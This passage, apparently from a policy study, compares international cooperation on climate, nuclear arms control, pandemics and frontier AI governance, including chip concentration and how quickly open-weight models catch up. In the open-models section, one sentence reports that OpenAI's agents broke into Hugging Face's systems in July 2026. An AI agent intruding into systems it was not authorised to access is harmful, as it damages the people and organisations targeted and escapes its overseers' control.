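The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008–12. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. Five months before governments agreed on the protocol, the US Senate passed a resolution 95–0 opposing any treaty that exempted developing countries from new commitments or would seriously harm the American economy. President Bill Clinton signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve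 it, and his successor, George W. Bush, rejected it in 2001.

The Senate vote is strong evidence that polarisation was not necessary to keep the United States out, since a less polarised chamber with the same views would have voted the same way. Some caution is needed because senators backed the resolution for different reasons. Some Democrats, such as John Kerry, wanted a climate treaty and saw the resolution as a bargaining position, while others wanted no treaty. The parties later moved much further apart on climate policy.

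Cost explains the difference between Kyoto and Montreal at least as well as politics does. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it only $12 billion in benefits. Later research has raised estimates of the damage from climate change, but American politicians judged the treaty on roughly these terms. In 1997 almost every industry used fossil fuels, and good substitutes were expensive. Kyoto also had no trade ban, so Canada, which was far from meeting its target, could leave in 2011 without losing any markets.

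Power diffusion made the problem harder. China emitted about a seventh of the world's carbon dioxide in 1997 and now emits nearly a third, while the American share has fallen from almost a quarter to about an eighth. The senators' objection to exempting China therefore became stronger as China grew. A treaty among the old industrial countries could no longer deliver most of the needed emissions cuts, even if all of them complied.

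The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States, after Russia ratified it. In return, the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Europe, Japan and Russia could act on emissions without American approval, although similar countries had stopped work on bioweapons inspections when the United States walked out.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. It must report on its progress and periodically submit a new target, but faces no penalty for missing the old one. These terms allowed China and India to join without accepting limits set by others, and allowed President Barack Obama to bring in the United States without Senate approval. In the last hours of the negotiations, American lawyers insisted on changing one "shall" to "should", because a binding duty to cut emissions would probably have required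 a Senate vote.

Direct bargaining between the two largest emitters also helped produce the Paris Agreement. In November 2014 Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' targets, which helped persuade others that both would take part. At that point, relations between the two countries mattered more than the number of countries negotiating.

Domestic polarisation has since done more obvious damage. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, each time after the presidency had changed parties. As the ratification models predict, a president could leave the agreement without the Senate because an earlier president had joined it that way. In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, which underlies the Paris Agreement and which the Senate had approved without serious opposition.

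No other country had left the Paris Agreement when the second American withdrawal took effect. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century if governments kept their pledges, and by 2.8°C under existing policies. It expected the American withdrawal to add about 0.1°C. That is a serious loss from one country's decision, but projected warming would exceed the agreement's 1.5°C goal by much more than that even if the United States had stayed.

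It is hard to say how much the agreement itself has achieved. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper during the 2010s, which gave governments a reason to build them regardless of their pledges. Rhodes and Kemp doubt that the agreement can hold warming to 2°C, because its enforcement is weak and nobody has shown that countries will keep strengthening their pledges. Its wide membership shows that countries found the terms acceptable, which was easier because they wrote the terms themselves.

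### Nuclear arms control after New START

The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, in the middle of the Cold War. The last agreement in this series, New START, allowed the United States and Russia each 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and a total of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. The US Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, despite growing polarisation. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits.

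New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia had offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year and that the United States never formally replied. American officials wanted a new agreement that would cover all Russian nuclear weapons and deal with China's growing arsenal. China refused to join talks before Russia and the United States had made cuts. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

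A third power makes it much harder to define a fair limit. If two rivals each insist on having at least as many warheads as the other, equal arsenals satisfy both. Suppose instead that three countries have a, b and c warheads, and that each wants at least as many as the other two combined, in case they join forces. The first two countries then require

a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c.

Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2c, so the third country can have no warheads. The same reasoning applies to the other two, so no agreement is possible unless all three disarm completely. Few governments would demand so much, but the example shows how the number of countries and the hostility between them can together prevent agreement. A country that did not expect the others to unite against it would have no reason to insist on matching their combined arsenals.

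The real arsenals produce a milder version of this dispute. *Три в уме*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, lists about 4,400 usable warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States, 620 for China, 290 for France and 225 for Britain. An American planner who adds up Russia and China gets 5,020, while a Russian planner who adds up the three NATO powers gets 4,215. Russia wants the French and British weapons to count, but France and Britain refuse, as China does, because their arsenals are far smaller. A further chain of rivalry links China, India and Pakistan, as India is developing missiles that can reach all of China while also planning for war with Pakistan.

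A deal between Russia and the United States would still be useful without China. The two countries still have around 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either of them has now. In January 2026 Trump said he would make a deal with Russia without China. Extending the old limits for a year was possible and would have left time to negotiate with both Russia and China.

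Hostility has also disrupted talks between two countries, where no third party complicated the bargaining. The United States broke off its strategic talks with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. China declined to continue talks with the United States after one meeting in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Both cases appear in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

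American officials met Russian and Chinese teams separately in February 2026, first in Washington and then in Geneva, where an official described the discussions as "a little bit more substantive", according to Arab News' *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue*. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first summit of the three countries in Shenzhen. In their statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The statement sets no limits on weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it also sets no timetable, and that Putin said it would not force any country to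 comply.

Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, calls the summit a missed opportunity in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He points out that these countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. In one small sign of movement, Xi's published remarks omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Trump also said that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 warheads in return for a halt to its build-up. On Kommersant's figures, such a cut would leave the United States with 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times as many as China.

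More modest agreements may be within reach. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China warn one another before launching certain missiles, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Russia already has such agreements with both of the others, and China voluntarily gave notice of Pacific missile tests in 2024 and 2026. A voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers might also suit China, which is unlikely to exceed that number even if it fills all its launchers. But such a limit would not restore New START's inspections, so each country would have to rely mainly on its own satellites and spies to check the other two.

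## Case evidence from pandemics

The cases in the last section took years or decades to unfold, whereas in 2020 almost every government faced the same virus within about three months, with the same great powers and institutions in place. This makes it easier to tell which failures came from the number of actors and which came from hostility, domestic politics or scarcity.

### The first weeks in Wuhan

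Under the International Health Regulations, governments must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that may threaten other countries, normally within 24 hours of recognising the danger. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health authority's website, not from the Chinese government. On 3 January, officials answered WHO's request for details. The same day, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private online group. The government did not publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January. By the time it sealed off Wuhan three days later, about five million people had left, according to the city's mayor.

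The most likely cause of this delay was domestic, though it was not polarisation. Local officials had reason to fear their superiors if they reported bad news, and the national government wanted to control what the public heard. The number of actors can't explain the delay, because one government controlled the information. Hostility from abroad isn't a good explanation either, since the United States and China had signed a trade deal on 15 January, and nine days later Trump publicly thanked China for its transparency.

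Dispersed power helped in the release of the SARS-CoV-2 genome. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January 2020, but the government had told them not to publish without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished its sequence on 5 January. On 11 January Edward Holmes, a virologist in Australia who worked with Zhang, put it online with Zhang's agreement. China officially shared sequences the next day, and the authorities temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory. The American company Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January.

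The mathematics is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here the unauthorised act was beneficial. If each of five laboratories has a 30 per cent chance of defying such an order, the chance that at least one will is 83 per cent. The same independence would be dangerous if the laboratories held instructions for making a virus deadlier.

WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after its expert committee had split over whether to do so. Many governments still did little, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response later called February a lost month. Any of these governments could have bought masks and expanded testing without anyone else's consent, so their inaction was mostly not a failure of joint action.

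### Rivalry at the United Nations

On 23 March 2020 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a worldwide ceasefire so that health workers could reach people in war zones. The Security Council did not back him until 1 July, when it unanimously asked for fighting to pause for at least 90 days. Most of the delay came from a dispute between the United States and China over whether to mention WHO, which Trump accused of covering up for China. In May the United States rejected even an indirect reference to the UN's "specialized health agencies". The final text did not mention WHO, but referred to a General Assembly resolution that praised it.

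The 193 members of the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the pandemic by consensus on 2 April, three months before the 15 members of the Security Council agreed on one. Agreement in the Assembly was easier partly because its resolutions aren't binding, but the difference is still hard to explain by the number of countries involved. Even the seven allies in the G7 failed to issue a joint statement in March, because the United States insisted on the phrase "Wuhan virus".

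Hostility between great powers doesn't always prevent joint action on a pandemic. In September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, the Security Council unanimously passed a resolution on Ebola, with about 130 countries as co-sponsors. The great powers weren't arguing over where Ebola came from or who was to blame for it, as they were over COVID-19 in 2020.

The Council's delay probably caused fewer deaths than the other failures of that year. Armed groups announced ceasefires in response to Guterres's appeal, but few lasted, and the Council could not make masks or vaccines.

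### Export bans between friends

By late April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of medical supplies or other goods because of the pandemic, according to the World Trade Organization. When Italy asked its European Union partners for masks at the end of February, none offered any at first. In early March, Germany and France restricted exports of protective equipment, even to other EU members.

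These governments were close allies, so hostility can't be the main cause. Masks were scarce, and a minister who allowed exports while local nurses went without would have faced fierce criticism at home. The European Commission then persuaded member states to lift restrictions on exports to one another and to control exports from the EU as a whole. This fits Keohane's argument that institutions can restore cooperation between countries with common interests, although countries outside the EU found supplies harder to get.

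Concentrated production made the shortage worse. Before the pandemic, China made about half of the world's masks, and in February it needed them at home. Spreading production across more countries would have made the world less dependent on any one government, but it would not have helped much if every producer had stopped exporting at the same time.

### COVAX

COVAX was a scheme to buy vaccines jointly and distribute them to rich and poor countries. WHO ran it with two organisations funded jointly by governments and foundations: Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, and CEPI, which pays for the development of vaccines against epidemics. Rich countries were meant to buy through COVAX too, which would have given it enough bargaining power to secure low prices and early delivery.

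COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to vaccinate about a fifth of each participating country's people. It delivered its first billion only in mid-January 2022. By then about a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three quarters in high-income countries. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that, in the first year of vaccination, vaccines would have prevented about 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries if every country had reached the 20 per cent target.

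Scarcity explains much of the shortfall in early 2021. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. When a deadly wave of infection struck India that spring, the government stopped most vaccine exports, and COVAX expected to be 190 million doses short by the end of June. India had been giving vaccines to its neighbours only weeks earlier, so hostility was an unlikely motive.

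Scarcity is a weaker explanation for 2021 as a whole. By the end of that year, people around the world had received about nine billion doses, more than four times COVAX's target. Rich countries had signed contracts directly with manufacturers before COVAX had much money to spend. Many also joined COVAX, but only as insurance. This is the free-riding that Olson and Barrett described. Each rich government had a better option outside the scheme and voters who wanted to be vaccinated first. Donations arrived late and sometimes close to expiry, and poorer countries refused more than 100 million such doses in December 2021 alone.

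Rivalry had mixed effects. The Trump administration stayed out of COVAX, citing the influence of WHO and China, and the Biden administration joined in 2021. But competition for influence gave China a reason to supply poorer countries with vaccines, and its companies had exported more than a billion doses by the end of 2021, mostly through sales. COVAX had delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries and territories by the time it closed at the end of 2023. Gavi estimates that it prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer countries it supplied.

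### Vaccines from competing countries and firms

Less than eleven months after Holmes published the genome, Britain authorised a vaccine developed by the German company BioNTech and its American partner Pfizer. By early 2021, developers in the United States, Germany, Britain, Russia, China and India all had vaccines in use. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths.

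CEPI's early funding of COVID-19 vaccines shows how a best-shot good should work. CEPI chose three projects in January 2020, a week before WHO declared an emergency, and only Moderna's led to a widely used vaccine. The University of Queensland abandoned its project because the vaccine caused false positives in HIV tests, and Inovio's never won approval. If the world had relied on one laboratory or government, it might have backed the wrong candidate.

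But the successful COVID-19 vaccine developers also needed concentrated wealth. The US government alone committed more than $10 billion to developing, manufacturing and buying vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Competition between states could also do harm. A Reuters investigation found in 2024 that the US military had secretly used fake social media accounts to discredit China's vaccine in the Philippines when Filipinos had few alternatives.

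### What foundations and companies could do

Private organisations could act without waiting for governments to agree. The Gates Foundation had helped establish Gavi and CEPI years earlier, and in 2020 it promised $300 million to help the Serum Institute expand vaccine production for poorer countries. GISAID, a non-profit database that scientists first built for influenza, gave laboratories a common place to share sequences of the new virus.

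Gavi and the Gates Foundation had much less power over the countries where factories were located, and could not overrule India's export restrictions. Manufacturers had more influence, because they decided whose orders to fill first and whether to share their technology. They also demanded protection from lawsuits over side effects, which delayed some deliveries. Having more actors therefore helped with inventing and financing vaccines, but it also created more points at which the scheme could fail to deliver them.

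### The amended health regulations

Governments responded to these failures with two sets of rules, one of which was a package of amendments to the IHR. Countries made more than 300 proposals and adopted a much shorter list by consensus in June 2024. The amendments took effect in most WHO member states on 19 September 2025 and, as the South Centre (2025) notes, give WHO no new powers.

The main change in the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations is a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. WHO can therefore declare one before these harms occur. But this would not have forced China to report sooner in 2019, or made other governments act on the warning in February 2020.

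Amendments to the IHR bind every member that doesn't object in time, so they are easier to bring into force than a treaty that each country must ratify. The United States objected in July 2025, although it had been taking part when the amendments passed by consensus, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025). The objection freed the United States from the new rules but did not stop other countries from applying them.

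### The Pandemic Agreement

The more ambitious response was a new treaty. The BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* reports that it was only the second agreement of this type that WHO members had reached, after a tobacco treaty in 2003. American negotiators were absent from the final talks because Trump had decided to leave WHO. The *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) says the last dispute was over whether companies should share their technology voluntarily or under stronger obligations.

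A committee of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved the Pandemic Agreement on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, and the full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists the eleven countries that abstained: Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. They belong to no common bloc, and their reasons differed. Slovakia objected on grounds of sovereignty. Iran and Paraguay first wanted to see the rules on sharing pathogens, which were unfinished, according to Cullinan's *Country After Country Endorse Pandemic Agreement in Enormous Show of Support* (2025).

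Members of the agreement would have to improve prevention and surveillance, including in animals, and cooperate on research, supply chains and finance. The most specific duty applies to manufacturers in the sharing system. During a pandemic, they would make 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produce available to WHO as they produce them, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices. This is meant to correct COVAX's greatest weakness, which was that richer buyers were ahead of it in line for supplies.

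The Third World Network, an advocacy group close to developing countries, complains that much of the rest of the text depends on voluntary commitments, especially on technology transfer and access to medical products. The criticism is fair, and Barrett's model may explain why so many countries could accept the text. Its duties would not stop another government from halting exports as India did, unless governments also agreed to let WHO's share leave the country.

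### Campaigns against the agreement

Opponents in several countries argue that the pandemic agreement would let WHO override national governments. Negotiators included a clause denying this, and IISD reports that WHO would have no authority to change national laws, ban travellers, or impose vaccinations or lockdowns.

Domestic opposition can still affect a government's position, as it did in Slovakia. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, a prominent vaccine sceptic, considers the agreement a violation of sovereignty, according to The Irish Times' *More than 120 countries back treaty to share vaccines in pandemics* (2025). Slovakia demanded a vote instead of the expected consensus, then abstained. In the United States, many of Trump's supporters call the agreement a "power grab", and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the assembly in a video that WHO was bloated and "moribund".

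In both countries the critics were in power, so it is hard to tell how much public campaigns changed policy and how much leaders acted on their own views. Governments in the same political camp also disagreed about the agreement. Hungary, then a close ally of Trump, welcomed it and said it did not infringe national sovereignty.

In Canada, opponents have focused on procedure. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from the partisan outlet Rebel News, objects that the cabinet could ratify the agreement without a vote in Parliament. The government has said it will decide whether to sign only after the remaining rules are complete. But it accepted the IHR amendments, so the campaign has not turned it against international health rules in general.

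The opposition also reached the UN General Assembly. In September 2026, objections from the United States and a few others prevented consensus on a non-binding declaration on pandemics, and in October the Assembly adopted it by 153 votes to three. allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus* names Argentina, Israel and the United States as the opponents. The American representative had objected to "divisive ideologies" in the text and to its references to the continuing talks on sharing pathogens. Three countries could force a vote but not stop the declaration, because the Assembly does not require unanimity.

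### The dispute over sharing pathogens

No country can yet sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement. Under the resolution that adopted it, signing can begin only after the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" (WHO, 2025). The annex would govern how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and what they receive when companies turn these into products.

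Countries were already arguing over access to virus samples and vaccines before COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might be unable to afford. Governments settled that dispute in 2011 with a scheme in which influenza vaccine makers promise supplies and money to WHO. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and other countries responded within days by banning travellers from the region.

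Governments can therefore have good reason to hesitate before sharing. Suppose that reporting a new virus costs a country $100 million in lost trade and tourism, and that the promised vaccines would be worth $300 million to it. If it weighs only these two amounts, it will report only if it thinks the chance of receiving the vaccines is above one in three. A binding contract can raise that chance even if the country's relations with the manufacturer don't improve.

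By July 2026, the talks had two rival proposals. The table draws on Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) and Cullinan's *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (2026).

| | Africa Group's "federated" model | European Union's "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Where samples and data stay | Under the control of the countries that provide them, in national or regional centres | In existing laboratories and databases, linked by common rules |
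| What manufacturers must do before access | Sign a binding contract with WHO | It depends on the route, and some databases stay open |
| Main advantage claimed | Poorer countries can count on receiving the benefits | More researchers and companies take part |

Buder points out that both proposals include a laboratory network that WHO would coordinate, legally binding contracts, and a permanent identifier for tracing a sample and its sequence. The proposals differ mainly over who controls the data and when a user's obligations begin.

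The EU and other industrialised countries fear that full obligations from the earliest stage would slow research and burden small companies. A company that studies 20 possible vaccines and sells one would have obligations for all 20 if they began at access, but for only one if they began at sale. A contract signed before access, with benefits due only from successful products, might satisfy both sides on this point, but it would not settle developing countries' demands for subscription fees, technology transfer and licences to manufacture.

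The dispute follows the old division between richer and poorer countries, not great-power rivalry. The Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 countries that works with the Africa Group, includes China and its military rival India, as well as Pakistan, which fought India in May 2025. On the other side, Switzerland has sought to protect its drug companies. Interests also differ among developing countries. According to CNA's *Final talks begin on missing piece for pandemic treaty* (2026), emerging economies such as South Africa want technology transfer, while the poorest countries care most about getting the products.

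The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, told a European Parliament committee in September 2026 that the annex was "ideologically driven" and that the world was very polarised over it. He is a party to the dispute, and each side's material interests explain the disagreement at least as well as ideology does. Delegates on both sides told the Third World Network that the negotiations a week later were calm and pleasant, despite isolated tensions (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Developing countries do not trust that the benefits will arrive, but this distrust need not involve hostility.

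The number of WHO member states complicates negotiations less than it might seem to, because most countries negotiate through a few groups. But a group's negotiators may have less freedom to compromise, since each member can object to a concession.

Negotiators missed their original deadline, and in May 2026 the assembly gave them another year. Their ninth round ended on 13 November with "significant progress" on both access and benefits, but no final text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March, before the assembly meets in May 2027. Even if it adopts the annex then, the agreement will take effect only after 60 ratifications.

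### Leaving the World Health Organization

American membership of WHO, like that of the Paris Agreement, has changed with the presidency. Trump gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020, Biden cancelled it in January 2021, and Trump ordered it again on his first day back in office. The United States says that its departure took effect on 22 January 2026. In his order, Trump criticised WHO for its handling of COVID-19, its susceptibility to political influence and for charging China far less than the United States. Domestic polarisation explains the reversals, and rivalry with China helps to explain his complaints. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would also leave.

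The United States had been WHO's largest donor, providing about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, or around 16 per cent of its income. WHO had planned a basic budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27, but members approved only $4.2 billion. They also agreed to raise membership fees by 20 per cent (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). China promised $500 million over five years, which per year is less than a sixth of the former American contribution. Other countries have thus replaced part of the money, as expected from Snidal's argument about small groups of leaders, but WHO still planned to cut more than a fifth of its staff. Several European governments were reducing aid at the same time, so the American withdrawal does not account for all of the shortfall.

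Since late 2025 the United States has also sought an alternative to WHO's sharing system by negotiating health aid agreements directly with African governments. Its draft terms asked them to share samples of dangerous pathogens with American authorities. Such deals could give the United States early warning without the annex. They could also weaken the Africa Group's bargaining position, if its members have already promised the United States the samples they are asking manufacturers to pay for.

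The effect on surveillance is harder to measure than the effect on funding. In a WHO survey of 108 of its country offices in early 2025, about two thirds reported that aid cuts had disrupted disease surveillance. The survey counted countries with any disruption, so it can't show how many outbreaks went unnoticed. It also covered all foreign aid cuts, not just the loss of American funding for WHO. A more specific case is the worldwide network of over 700 laboratories that test for measles and rubella. The United States paid the entire cost of the network, about $8 million a year, and in March 2025 WHO warned that it might have to close. Dozens of other governments could afford that sum, but none had needed to pay it while the United States did.

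## Case evidence from advanced AI

Only a handful of companies can train the most capable AI models, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. An agreement to limit these models could therefore start with very few members, whereas pandemic control needs help from almost every country. Whether such a small agreement would still be enough a year later depends on how fast everyone else catches up.

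### Who can build a leading model

Training a leading model takes vast numbers of specialised chips, so chip ownership is a rough guide to who could train one. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. Ownership has become more concentrated since early 2024, when the five American companies' share was 63 per cent.

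OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the owners of chips are not always their users. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for five leading American developers. The unit is the computing power of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
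| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, these five developers used about 6.1 million AI chips, roughly a third of the world total. Much of the rest did other work, such as choosing which adverts and posts people see, but some of those chips could train models instead. An agreement among the five developers would therefore not cover most of the world's AI chips unless it also bound the chips' owners. The owners could help enforce it, because a cloud company can refuse to rent chips to a developer that breaks the rules.

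Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nobody knows China's total precisely. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power, but the figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. A treaty that capped each country's chips would have to allow for errors of that size.

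Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. This gives an agreement among a few parties an unusual means of enforcement, since whoever controls TSMC's sales can limit what others build. But it also gives China a strong reason to make its own chips, and Taiwan is the territory over which China and the United States are most likely to fight. China has made little progress in replacing TSMC's chips so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading supplier, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

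### How quickly open models follow

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 151.6 when it came out in April. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model Google had released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

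Other measures suggest a longer gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months in October. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months on its own cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The gap had previously been six to ten months. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost half, which would make the general figure nearer eight months than four. Even eight months is short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. The Pandemic Agreement took more than three years.

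A company can refuse to serve a customer who uses its closed model to write malware, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. AISI therefore describes the risk from releasing a dangerous model as irreversible. The unilateralist's curse applies because one developer can release such a model even if all the others decide not to. The lag before open models catch up still gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools.

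Open models can also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A critic in the same article replies that criminals can change their methods within a week, but a hospital cannot. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models reportedly leaves out open ones.

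### What a small agreement could control

If all the leading closed developers stopped improving their models for a year while open developers four months behind continued at their usual pace, the open developers would catch up after four months and end the year eight months ahead. They might slow down, though, if they had been learning from the leaders' methods and outputs. At half their usual pace, they would catch up after eight months and end the year two months ahead. A pause among the leaders could therefore gain time, but a long one would need the followers' agreement.

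Legislators often use training computation to decide which developers to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", although officials can also designate models below that threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The table applies both thresholds to Epoch AI's estimates.

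| Model and release date | Weights | Training computation | Score | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | No | No |

On these figures, Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 six months after its release, using little more than 1 per cent of the computation. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and GPT-5 may actually be above the American threshold. But the open models used so much less computation that even large errors in the estimates would not account for the difference.

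Thresholds of this kind cover the companies at the frontier but not those just behind them. If the computation needed for a given skill fell by two-thirds each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to drop to about 10²⁵ within two years to keep covering equally capable models, and each reduction would bring in more developers. A minilateral agreement, one among the few actors that matter most, could therefore delay a dangerous capability, but once many developers could reach it, safety would become a weakest-link good, determined by the least careful of them.

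### Summits and the United Nations

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, a fairly small group of governments agreed on a clear warning that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. The signatories were the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

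The Paris summit of February 2025 gave more attention to economic opportunity and access. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain declined. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government thought the statement did not address national security enough. Two close allies refused the same document for nearly opposite reasons, so the refusals are hard to attribute to hostility or to the number of countries taking part.

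In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, again including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration with no binding duties. Barrett's model predicts this combination of wide membership and light obligations.

The UN has gone a little further. In August 2025 its members agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular "global dialogue" on governing AI, though not its military uses. The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the experts in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not stop the panel, but the panel can only assess evidence and cannot inspect companies. Most of the companies it would want to inspect are in the United States.

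At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi had called for international cooperation in July and later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

Each position suits the country's own industry. The leading American developers sell access to closed models and have most of the chips, while Chinese companies with fewer chips can win users and influence by giving models away. China would therefore lose more from a ban on publishing dangerous weights, and the United States would lose more from an equal cap on computing power. In principle, the two governments could agree to both limits as a trade, which is an argument for bargaining between two powers instead of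 waiting for 190 countries to agree.

### Washington and Beijing

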